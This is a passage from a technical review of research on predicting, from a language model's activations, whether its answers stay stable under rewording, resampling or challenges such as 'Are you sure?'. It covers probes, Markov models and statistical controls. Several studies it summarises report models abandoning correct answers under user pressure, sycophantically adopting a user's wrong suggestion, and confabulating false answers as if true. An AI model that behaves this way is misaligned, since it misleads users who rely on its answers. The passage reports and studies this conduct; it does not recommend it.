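| Milan | (4, 0) | (9, 1) |
| Seville | (0, 3) | (5, 4) |

Milan and Seville both moved by $(5, 1)$. Subtracting this shared shift puts Marseille at $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1 from its original position. The distances between the three original positions are 3, 4 and 5, with a median of 4, so $d = 1/4 = 0.25$. Without this subtraction, $d$ would have been about 1.35.

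If the other three kinds of change give 0.5, 1 and 2, the median of the four values is 0.75 and the score is $1/1.75 \approx 0.57$. Replacing the 2 with 20 would not change the score, so an item that moves a lot under translation alone can still look fairly stable.

The score also ignores harm that the shared shift causes. If translation moved every activation in exactly the same way and the model then got every question wrong, every item would still score 1. This matters because the shared shift accounted for 93.2 to 95.8% of the squared displacement in the real data.

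The rest was still large compared with the distances between items. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on facts was 0.407, which implies an average $D$ of at least 1.46, so a fact's activation moved, on average, further than the typical distance between two different facts in the same relation.

To check that the measure responds to content, Shi and colleagues replaced a fact with another from the same relation. This changed the score by 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for changes that kept the fact.

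### A visible gap and a small gain

To test whether the score predicts later answers, Shi and colleagues kept only items that the model had answered correctly in the original wording. Accuracy on the reworded items is therefore the share of answers that stayed correct. For each kind of rewording, they calculated the score without that kind and then measured accuracy on it, so that the score and the accuracy did not come from the same rewordings.

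In Qwen2.5-7B, later accuracy was 83.8% for items with high internal stability and 66.3% for items with low stability. Items with high stability also had higher later accuracy in the other models and kinds of change compared.

Another test gave a less impressive result. Shi and colleagues built a classifier that uses the model, the relation and the kind of change to predict whether an answer will change. Adding the item's own displacement raised the classifier's AUROC by 1.20 points (0.012). When they corrected each displacement with the map for the wrong kind of change, the gain fell to 0.11 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The improvement therefore seems to come from information specific to the item, but it is small.

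A gap of 17.5 percentage points and a gain of 1.20 AUROC points are compatible, partly because the gap is less useful for prediction than it looks. If the two accuracy figures describe the most and least stable quarters of the questions, and the other quarters are evenly spaced between them, ranking questions by quarter would predict lost answers with an AUROC of only about 0.60. Even in the least stable quarter, about two thirds of the answers survive.

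Adding such a weak predictor to a better one does not help much, even if its information is entirely new. Let $z$ be the point on a standard normal curve below which a share equal to the AUROC lies. For two scores with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread and independent information,

$$z_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$$

An existing classifier with an AUROC of 0.70 has $z_1 = 0.524$, and a new score with an AUROC of 0.60 has $z_2 = 0.253$. Together they give $z = 0.582$, or an AUROC of 0.72. The new score raises the AUROC by only 0.02, although it would show a clear gap between groups if tested alone.

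Overlap between the stability score and the classifier's other inputs reduces the gain further. If the stable items come mostly from relations that the model usually answers correctly, a classifier that is given the relation already has much of the same information. The published figures do not show how much of the difference is due to overlap, because the tests also measured different outcomes. The gap is in how often one model lost right answers, while the classifier predicted whether answers changed and had the model's identity as an input. In a separate comparison, adding the stability score to features of the model's output raised the AUROC for predicting failures in Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.7150 to 0.7169.

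The paper also uses a score called knowledge topology stability, which measures whether the distances between items in a relation keep the same order when the questions change. The gap was wider with this score in Qwen2.5-7B, where later accuracy was 90.1% in high-scoring relations and 65.8% in low-scoring ones. But all items in a relation share one score, so the score cannot predict which of two facts from the same relation will be less stable.

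### More stable models are not more accurate

Within a model, more stable items kept their right answers more often. Across the 16 models, there was no such relationship. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation between accuracy and latent state stability is about 0.05. A few models show why:

| Model | Average accuracy | Latent state stability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4% | 0.545 |
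| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% | 0.480 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 70.9% | 0.606 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 75.5% | 0.532 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.4% | 0.677 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.8% | 0.666 |

Model size had no consistent effect either, although the smallest model in each family was the least stable on average. A comparison of 43 more models gave similar results. For instance, Phi-4 was more accurate than Phi-2 but less stable.

Stability can be high in a model that almost always fails. Gemma-3-1B solved only 2.2% of the maths problems, yet its maths activations scored 0.684, higher than those of any Qwen2.5 model.

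The ranking of models also depends heavily on how the score is calculated. When Shi and colleagues did not divide by the typical distance between items, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the original, compared with 0.65 for items. Activations can be more widely spread in some models than in others, so comparisons between models are harder to interpret than comparisons between items in one model.

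### Patching shows where the answer is

Shi and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They ran a reworded question, replaced the activation at its last token with the one from the original question, and checked whether the model gave the right answer. As a control, they used the activation from a different item in the same relation, such as Milan instead of Marseille. Each run changed one layer, and the table gives the share of right answers recovered:

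| Depth in the model | Same item | Different item |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 50–75% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Final quarter | 0.87 | 0.07 |

In the middle of the model, the identity of the item hardly affected the answer, probably because later layers could still gather information from the other tokens in the question. In the final quarter of the model, the replacement largely determined the answer.

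This is strong evidence that the late activations contain information the model uses to answer, but it does not show that their stability matters. Each patch replaced the entire vector, including whatever directly determines the next token. At the last layer, that vector completely determines the first token of the answer in any model, so a high recovery rate there is unsurprising.

The experiment also did not compare recovery between items with high and low stability scores. To test the score itself, a researcher could move the activations of stable items as far as those of unstable items typically move. If distance from the original position matters, this should flip more answers than an equally large change in a direction unrelated to the usual movement.

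### Repeated challenges and long-run accuracy

Shi and colleagues posed each variant as a new question. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues instead challenged the same answer repeatedly, sending "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row after a multiple-choice question. Their main tests used GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now outdated.

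On maths questions, the follow-up "Think again" lowered Gemini's accuracy from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%. When He and colleagues repeated 500 questions without a follow-up, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the decline came from the follow-ups.

They described the process with a two-state Markov model, in which an answer is either right or wrong and its next state depends only on its current one. Let $p_{TF}$ be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong after a follow-up, and $p_{FT}$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at turn $i$, then

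$$a_{i+1} = (1 - p_{TF})\,a_i + p_{FT}\,(1 - a_i)$$

Accuracy stops changing when the model loses as many right answers as it gains. Setting $a_{i+1} = a_i$ gives the long-run accuracy:

$$a_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}$$

Suppose a model starts at 40% accuracy, then loses 30% of its right answers and corrects 10% of its wrong ones at each follow-up. Its accuracy falls to 34% after one follow-up, 30.4% after two and 28.2% after three, approaching $0.1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 25\%$.

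Long-run accuracy does not measure how often answers change. If the two rates were 3% and 1%, long-run accuracy would still be 25%, but accuracy after nine follow-ups would be about 35%. Once accuracy had settled, 1.5% of questions would switch between right and wrong at each turn, compared with 15% in the original example. The calculation also does not count changes from one wrong answer to another.

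Long-run accuracy can also rise above the starting point without better reasoning. A model that picked randomly among five options at every turn would approach 20% accuracy. On a very difficult exam, GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points. He and colleagues suggest that random switching may explain the gain.

They estimated the transition rates on 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. For "Think again", the predictions at turn ten were off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini. The error for Gemini is large compared with a total fall in accuracy of about 10 points.

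The long-run figures need even more caution because they extend beyond the observed turns. Under "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4%, but the formula gives 25.8% in the long run. The formula assumes that the fiftieth challenge would have the same effect as the first nine.

Good predictions of average accuracy also reveal little about individual questions. The Markov model gives every right answer the same chance of becoming wrong, but a small set of unstable questions might account for most of the changes, and the averages could look similar. A probe can help only if some questions are less stable than others.

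### Forecast the next change

He and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3 4B to look for such differences. The probes used the activation at the last token before each reply to predict whether the answer would change at the next follow-up. Unchanged answers were more common, so the researchers balanced the data to make both outcomes equally frequent. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time.

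For "Think again", the probe's score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.89 at layer 3 and then stayed nearly constant. For "You are wrong", it never exceeded 0.58. "Are you sure?" produced too few changes to analyse. The paper's figure labels these values as predicted probabilities, but they are probably accuracies, because the method section gives accuracy as the measure and average predicted probabilities would normally stay near 0.5 on balanced data.

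A probe with 89% accuracy on balanced data would give many false warnings at a realistic rate of change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers change, and the probe correctly classifies 89% of both the changed and unchanged answers. It flags 89 of the 100 changed answers but also 99 of the 900 unchanged ones, so only 47% of its warnings are correct. Predicting "no change" every time would be right in 90% of cases, slightly more often than the probe, but would never identify a change. With 58% accuracy, only 13% of the probe's warnings would be correct, barely above the 10% base rate.

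The source of the 89% is also unclear. He and colleagues do not report whether they kept all turns of each conversation on the same side of the split. The result levels off very early in the model, so the probe may have detected something simple, such as the length of the conversation or whether the answer had changed before. They report no error bars and tested one model on one dataset.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a safer procedure for a similar problem, predicting whether a model will fail at a task with many steps. The researchers kept all attempts at the same task in the same fold and compared the probe with a baseline that used only the token position and the number of turns. A baseline for predicting answer changes should also include the number of earlier changes.

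### Predict variation from one run

A model's answers can also vary when no one challenges them. Measuring this variation by semantic entropy requires about ten sampled answers per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen and colleagues tested whether activations from a single run could replace the samples.

For each training question, they calculated the semantic entropy, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, and labelled it high or low. They chose the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from one activation, recorded either just before the model started its answer or at the end of it.

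On four question sets, the probes that read the end of the answer predicted high entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the data. The probes that read the activation before the answer did only slightly worse, so the model's activations contain some information about how much its answers will vary before it has written anything.

Part of this success can come from recognising the type of question. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probe's AUROC for Llama-2-7B was very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think the probe mostly recognised yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy because their answers can have few different meanings. Such a probe would predict variation on held-out questions without detecting anything about the model's uncertainty.

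Another experiment is harder to explain this way because it kept the questions the same. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although its training data had no such passages. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would test whether the probe responded to the useful information or to the prompt's length.

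### Transfer to new tasks

Kossen and colleagues also tested the probes on datasets absent from training, but here they measured how well the probes detected wrong answers. In three smaller models giving short answers, the entropy probes' AUROC was 7.7 to 10.5 points higher than that of probes trained on correctness. On datasets seen in training, the two kinds of probe performed similarly. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy transfers better because it is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

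Detecting wrong answers is the wrong test for a study of stability. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that models can repeat the same wrong answer with almost no variation. A low semantic entropy score for such an answer misses the error but correctly predicts that the answer is stable. On a trivia set, semantic entropy detected Qwen3-4B's errors with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.888 for a probe trained on correctness. For Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy did better than the probe, at 0.884 against 0.813.

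The label used to train a probe matters more than the name of the method. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false answers, includes a "semantic entropy probe" trained on the labels "correct" and "hallucination", so the probe's results do not show whether activations predict variation between samples.

Most later studies of transfer have the same limitation. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025), probes on Llama-2-7B that worked on one multiple-choice dataset did poorly on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reviews mixed results, including probes that transferred between similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that raw activations predicted correctness well on familiar benchmarks, while more structured features were more robust on new ones.

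*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to testing whether predictions of variation transfer. In that study, a small network learned to predict the whole distribution of a model's sampled answers from the prompt. Moving the network between a trivia set and an exam lowered its AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 0.04 to 0.05. Its AUROC for judging whether an answer belonged to a question fell from about 0.95 to between 0.75 and 0.84, so the predicted distributions remained informative but became less precise.

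A probe can be used to make predictions only when it is confident. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used probes on the last token of the prompt to predict what Llama-3.1-8B would do after writing out its reasoning. They set a confidence threshold on validation data and made a prediction only when the probe's confidence exceeded it. In predicting whether the model would decline to answer, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, but the share of questions they covered ranged from about 15% on one dataset to 83% on another.

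This approach also transferred to some extent. When Ashok and May trained probes on other datasets of the same type and used the probes' confident predictions in place of the model's full reasoning, average accuracy fell by 2.3%. The probes did worse when the model wrote longer replies, and they could not reliably predict whether an answer would be wrong.

Predicting whether the model would be confident in its reply was the hardest task that Ashok and May considered feasible, and the probes typically covered only about 4% of cases. One version of the test was easier than a real forecast because it included only the most and least confident quarters of replies. A study of whether answers flip should include the middle cases and report both coverage and accuracy, since the probe may be confident only about answers that were unlikely to change anyway.

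## Rule out explanations that need no special internal pattern

A probe can predict flips on new questions without having found anything special inside the model. Flips may be more common when the model gives its answer a low probability, when most models find the question hard, or when the question has a certain wording. A researcher could then predict flips from the answer's probability, from a different model, or from the question's wording. Most studies that controlled for these explanations predicted errors, not flips, so we can only infer what their results mean for stability.

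### Output confidence

An answer with a large margin survives most rewordings, and a probe may do no more than read that margin early. A partial correlation tests this by removing from both the probe's score and stability whatever confidence predicts about them, then correlating what is left. With $p$ for the probe's score, $s$ for stability and $c$ for output confidence,

$$r_{ps \cdot c} = \frac{r_{ps} - r_{pc}\,r_{cs}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pc}^2)(1 - r_{cs}^2)}}$$

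The numerator subtracts the correlation that confidence would produce by itself. The denominator rescales the result, because less variation remains.

Suppose the correlation is 0.50 between probe and stability, 0.70 between probe and confidence, and 0.60 between confidence and stability. Then

$$r_{ps \cdot c} = \frac{0.50 - 0.70 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.64}} = \frac{0.08}{0.571} \approx 0.14$$

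Confidence alone would produce a correlation of 0.42, which accounts for most of the original 0.50. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation that remains after controlling for confidence runs from about 0 to 0.27, so a study of that size could barely distinguish it from zero.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied this method to 14 models from six families. The outcome was the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Carmichael trained linear probes on activations and measured the rank correlation between their scores and the loss. Controlling for the probability of the model's most likely next token and the length of the activation vector removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range of 43.8 to 75.8%. In the smallest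 GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, and the probability control accounted for the entire drop.

The 60.3% figure does not apply to stability, because loss is calculated from the same output probabilities as confidence. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11 when that token comes next and at least 2.3 otherwise. Stability under rewording depends on the model's probabilities for other prompts, so its link to confidence could be weaker. Carmichael also used an unusual kind of probe, trained to predict whether a token's loss was higher than expected from the two controls. The probes' scores still largely followed confidence, and an ordinary probe might lose even more.

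A single number can also fail to measure confidence fully. When Carmichael added the entropy of the next-token probabilities as a third control, the remaining correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211 in GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 in Qwen2.5-7B. Before any controls, the correlation in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.650.

A stability study faces this problem whenever it measures confidence by the probability of the first token and the answers are several words long. Suppose the pattern has a correlation of 0.8 with the model's true confidence in its answer, true confidence has a correlation of 0.7 with stability, and the pattern and stability have no other connection. The raw correlation between the pattern and stability is then 0.56, and controlling for true confidence would reduce it to zero. But if the researcher's measure has a correlation of only 0.8 with true confidence, controlling for that measure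 leaves a partial correlation of 0.32, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a special pattern.

The remainder also varies between models in ways that size does not explain. Researchers trained the Pythia models on the same data with much the same procedure. Six of the eight sizes had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. The other two, which have 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, had correlations of about 0.10, below the level that Carmichael treats as detectable. One of these two, with 1.4 billion parameters, reached 0.314 early in training but then lost most of that correlation, even though it kept getting better at predicting text. A result from one model is therefore a poor predictor of the result from another.

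### When the control removes a real effect

The pattern may stabilise answers by raising the model's confidence in them. Controlling for confidence would then remove the effect the researcher is looking for. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, the pattern could be responsible for the whole correlation of 0.56, and the partial correlation would still be zero.

A partial correlation of zero shows that the pattern adds no information beyond the model's confidence. The pattern may still matter, because the correlations are the same whether it produces the confidence or only reflects it.

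The strength of this objection depends on the kind of stability. When a researcher resamples a one-token answer from the same prompt, the output probabilities determine how often it will change. Once the researcher has accounted for all of those probabilities, no internal pattern can improve the prediction, even if it controls the answer. A pattern could still help predict whether the answer changes when the question is reworded, because the probabilities for the original question do not determine the answers to other versions of it.

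Controlling for confidence can even create a correlation. Suppose a pattern and the model's familiarity with a topic both raise confidence, with a correlation of 0.6 each, but are unrelated to each other. Familiarity has a correlation of 0.5 with stability, while the pattern has none, and confidence itself has no effect. Confidence and stability then have a correlation of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, and the formula gives

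$$r_{ps \cdot c} = \frac{0 - 0.6 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.91}} \approx -0.24$$

If a strong pattern and familiarity both raise confidence, then among questions with equal confidence, those with a stronger pattern tend to be less familiar. If less familiar questions also get less stable answers, the pattern will appear to be linked to instability even though it has no effect on it.

The wording of a question is fixed before the model computes anything, so the pattern cannot have caused it, and controlling for wording cannot remove an effect of the pattern. Confidence arises later, so the pattern may influence it, and controlling for confidence could remove part of the pattern's effect. A study should therefore report the correlation both with and without the control for confidence.

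### Question difficulty

Question difficulty could completely explain a correlation, as it did in the table of easy and hard questions in the first section. But measuring difficulty by the model's own accuracy raises the same problem as confidence did, because the pattern may affect accuracy. Other models' accuracy on the same questions is a more independent measure.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to other models' activations. They trained linear probes to predict whether one model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, would answer a question correctly. One probe used Qwen's own activations at the end of the question. Others used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B reading the same question, or those of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. A peer model's activations cannot contain anything private to Qwen. If they predict Qwen's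 correctness as well as Qwen's own do, the useful information is probably about the question.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage over the best alternative. They did slightly better for Gemma on factual questions, but not for Qwen or Llama, and not for any model in mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe on Llama's activations can therefore predict fairly well whether Qwen will be right by detecting whether Llama will be. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

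On these questions, a model's own activations were better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was about 5% of the distance between the best alternative probe's score and a perfect score. For example, an increase in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.525 closes 5% of that gap. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as another source of activations, the gains for the original three models were between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. There was still no advantage in mathematics.

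The published gains and percentages imply that, on the factual questions where models disagreed, a model's own probe had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, and below 0.60 even at the best layers. Ashuach and colleagues attribute the low scores to questions near the limit of what the models know, where success is harder to predict.

The test also puts the peer model at a disadvantage. Its activations may show that it will answer correctly, but on these questions the target model is always wrong when the peer is right. Some of the gap may come from this signal misleading the peer probes, not from extra information in the target's own activations. The target's advantage did grow with depth, from around zero in the early layers, which fits the explanation that each model's later layers contain traces of what it recalled.

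These results concern correctness, but the same design could be used to study stability. A researcher could train one probe on Qwen's activations and another on Llama's to predict which of Qwen's answers will flip. If the two probes predict equally well, properties of the questions are probably enough to explain their performance. Qwen's answers could still depend on the pattern its probe found, though, because two models trained on similar text could each depend on a similar pattern.

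### Clues in the text

An activation contains information about the text the model has just read, so a probe may succeed by recognising words. The direct check is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare its performance with the probe's.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, made this comparison for a label that is close to stability. Four models that reason in writing before they answer received science questions at the end of a conversation in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Each model had answered the questions correctly in most neutral trials. Duszenko wanted to find the sentences in the reasoning that committed a model to the user's suggestion, and did so by resampling. If $a_{\text{before}}$ is the share of 20 continuations that reach the right answer when the model restarts just before a sentence, and $a_{\text{after}}$ is the share when it continues from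 the end of that sentence, the sentence's importance is

$$\text{Imp} = a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}$$

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 5 of 20 are correct after it, the sentence's importance is $0.80 - 0.25 = 0.55$. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if its importance reaches a chosen threshold. The label therefore depends on how the model's answers change under pressure, although it reflects changes in correctness rather than every change of answer.

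Duszenko trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence. The text baseline used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. With a threshold of 0.2, balanced accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Activations | Text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
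| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

Word counts matched the 74% accuracy that activations achieved for Qwen-7B, so that accuracy alone is not evidence of an internal sign of sycophancy. But at a threshold of 0.5, which selects only the most influential sentences, activations beat word counts by 5.1 points for Qwen-7B and 3.1 for Qwen-1.5B.

The comparison behind the 15.2-point difference is too weak to support Duszenko's conclusion that sycophancy in the Llama model is an internal shift that is not visible in the text. TF-IDF ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the user is wrong and I am right" from "the user is right and I am wrong". The activation at the end of a sentence can also contain information from the whole conversation before it. A better baseline would be a separate language model that predicts the same label from all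 the text up to that point.

The cross-validation split may also have raised the activation probe's score. In the Llama data, 101 sycophantic responses contained 1,462 anchors at a threshold of 0.5, or about 14 each. Duszenko describes the cross-validation as stratified, which balances the labels but does not by itself keep sentences from one conversation in the same fold. If those sentences were in both the training and test data, a probe could score higher by recognising the conversation, which activations probably identify better than the words of one sentence do.

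The result for Falcon is hard to interpret for a different reason. Duszenko's paper reports an accuracy of 79.3% at layer 34 in one analysis and exactly 50% at the same layer in another. A classifier that gives every case the same label has a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, so the second result may come from a failure in training the probe. Duszenko instead suggests that the missing signal is in Falcon's state-space layers, a second kind of memory that Falcon combines with ordinary attention.

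When the text is the question, a text baseline is safer than a control for confidence, because the internal pattern cannot have affected the question. In Duszenko's study, however, the text is the model's own reasoning. If a pattern caused the model to write "the user has a point", a probe for that pattern would do worse than a text baseline, even though the pattern produced the sentence. Probing at the end of the question avoids this problem, but the sycophancy probes were only 55 to 68% accurate there.

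### What activations add to everything else

Testing rival explanations one at a time can leave a probe with credit it does not deserve, because confidence, difficulty and wording might each explain part of its success. Incremental value tests them together. A researcher first builds the best prediction possible without activations, then adds the activations and measures the improvement:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{activations}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

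*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested whether activations improved on an unusually thorough baseline. The baseline had five parts: the answer itself, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, the prompt, and generation signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. A separate classifier scored each part, and a final classifier combined the five scores. The version with activations added a sixth score and was otherwise identical.

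They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, a model read a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to supply its catalogue number. A response was wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. The other task was a multiple-choice exam. The last column gives the gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, calculated from the published figures:

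| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, exam | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, exam | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. In the recall task, activations alone detected errors much better than in the exam but added far less. For Qwen, the invented catalogue number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.9826, compared with 0.94 for the probe. The number's AUROC was this high partly because the same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data.

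Llama often explained its choice on the exam, but the original baseline included only the text of the option it chose. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline rose to 0.7689 and Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, which is 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. With this change, the four gains close 14 to 17% of their respective gaps. The raw gains differ greatly between the tasks mostly because the recall baseline left little room for improvement.

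When Li and colleagues weakened the baseline by removing its generation signals, the activations seemed to add more, although the combined prediction became worse. A large gain may therefore mean only that the researcher left something out of the baseline. A small gain can also come from a poor choice of classifier. Reading Qwen's activations with a small neural network instead of a linear probe reduced the gain on the exam from 0.0289 to 0.0045, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

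The outcome in this study was again error, but the five parts, including agreement between repeated samples of the original question, would need little change to make a good baseline for stability under rewording. The 0.012 gain that Shi and colleagues reported for latent state stability came from a similar comparison, but their classifier started with much less information. If the outcome is stability under resampling, the baseline must use different samples from those that define the outcome. Otherwise, it will contain the result it is supposed to predict.

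### A conclusion that changed with the baseline

How the output is measured can reverse a conclusion. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions with known answers to calculate the average difference between a model's activations after right and wrong answers. For each new question, the researchers chose the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80% on the ARC-Challenge science questions this way, compared with 48% when they used the model's output probabilities. The direction was more accurate than the output probabilities in five models, and the researchers concluded that models contain more information about correctness than they use.

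The paper's listing now has a different title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and a new abstract that covers 12 models. It gives no reason for the change, but the new results suggest that the original scoring method was the reason. The original study used cloze scoring, which presents each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and calculates the average log-probability of the option's words. In the usual exam format, the model is given all the options with letters and picks a letter. According to the new abstract, the direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons on knowledge tests, but it did worse than the best lettered output in all 36.

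The old baseline had underestimated what the models could express in their output, and the direction had not become less accurate than that baseline. Hua and colleagues found large differences between scoring methods, which shows how easily such an underestimate can happen. The original figures are therefore usable only as comparisons with cloze scoring, and they do not support the claim that activations contain more information than the output.

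TruthfulQA was the exception in the new abstract. In the original study it also produced the largest gains, about 38 to 52 points over cloze scoring, but only when the 50 questions came from TruthfulQA itself. In three smaller models, a direction learned from science questions gained just 5 to 13 points. One possible reason is that true answers in TruthfulQA are worded differently from false ones, and that 50 questions are enough to learn the difference. A text-only classifier trained on the same 50 questions would test this.

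Researchers studying stability can make the same mistake. If a probe predicts flips better than the cloze probability of an answer does, they should also compare the probe with the answer's probability in the format the model used.

### Decisions, facts and stability

Whether activations should add anything to a prediction depends on the outcome being predicted. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared two kinds of outcome in the same models. The study used 784 questions, including some about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. A model could answer correctly, decline to answer, or confabulate, which means giving a false answer as if it were true. One probe predicted whether the answer would be correct. Another predicted, for the remaining questions, whether the model would decline or confabulate.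 Both probes used activations at the last token of the prompt.

Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines that used only the prompt. The simplest counted words. The second used features such as length and the year mentioned, the third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the expected difficulty. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than the baseline on all questions and 3.0 points better on those about events before the cutoff, and it did 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions alone. All three differences were within the variation between parts of the data. Kazei also notes that choosing the best of 29 layers favours the probe, so margins within a couple of points of zero mean little.

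Probes on the activations distinguished declining from confabulating 7.4 points better than the best baseline in Qwen and 16.3 points better in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the difference was only 2.2 points, within the noise. Qwen declined only questions about events after its cutoff, so its probe might have detected just that a question mentioned a recent year. But when Kazei compared only questions about events after the cutoff, the probe's advantage in Qwen rose to 9.6 points.

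Kazei explains the contrast by what a model has to encode. The late activations help produce the model's decision to decline, so they must contain that decision in some form. But the model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on how the answer relates to the world.

A model may still represent correctness, even though it need not. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Kazei found that activations improved the prediction of correctness by 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. Yet Carmichael measured a partial correlation of only 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, among the lowest of any model tested. The studies used different texts and outcomes, but their different controls could also explain the contrast. Kazei's baselines include the question but not the model's output probabilities, while Carmichael controlled for output confidence. Activations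 that encoded only the model's confidence could therefore improve greatly on Kazei's baselines and still show little correlation under Carmichael's control.

The result on declining has the same gap. Kazei checked which next words the probe's direction favoured in Qwen. The top ten tokens were all variants of "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe was detecting the word Qwen was about to write. The probability of "As" in the output would probably have predicted the refusals about equally well, so the 7.4 points show that the prompt alone is not enough to predict refusals, but they don't show that activations improve on predictions made from the output.

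Stability, like refusal, is a fact about the model, so we can measure it without knowing the right answer. But a refusal happens in one run, whereas stability depends on how the outputs of several runs compare. A model processing one wording of a question doesn't need to represent what it would answer to another.

The probabilities that determine how much a model's answers vary under resampling come directly from its activations, so the activations must contain this information, at least for the first token. A probe can still save computation when answers are long, but anything learned from it could eventually be learned from the outputs.

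Predicting stability under rewording is more like predicting correctness. The model answers each wording in a separate run, and no information passes between runs, so activations can predict stability only through what the runs share, such as how well the model knows the topic. Much of that may also be predictable from a peer model or the text of the question.

A challenge such as "Are you sure?" is different because the model's second reply belongs to the same conversation. Through attention, the model can use information it computed while reading the question, including information that had no effect on its first answer. A pattern could therefore influence whether the model changes its answer when challenged without affecting its initial confidence. For this reason, challenges are the most promising case in which to look for a pattern that predicts stability better than the first answer's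 probabilities, the question's text and a peer model's activations combined.

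## Change the pattern and measure stability again

Some evidence suggests that activations help predict how a model will respond to a challenge. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For Qwen3-4B, the probability of the chosen option predicted, with an AUROC of 0.797, which right answers the model would abandon. Adding a probe on the activation just before the first answer raised the AUROC to 0.841, and two of the other three tests showed similar gains.

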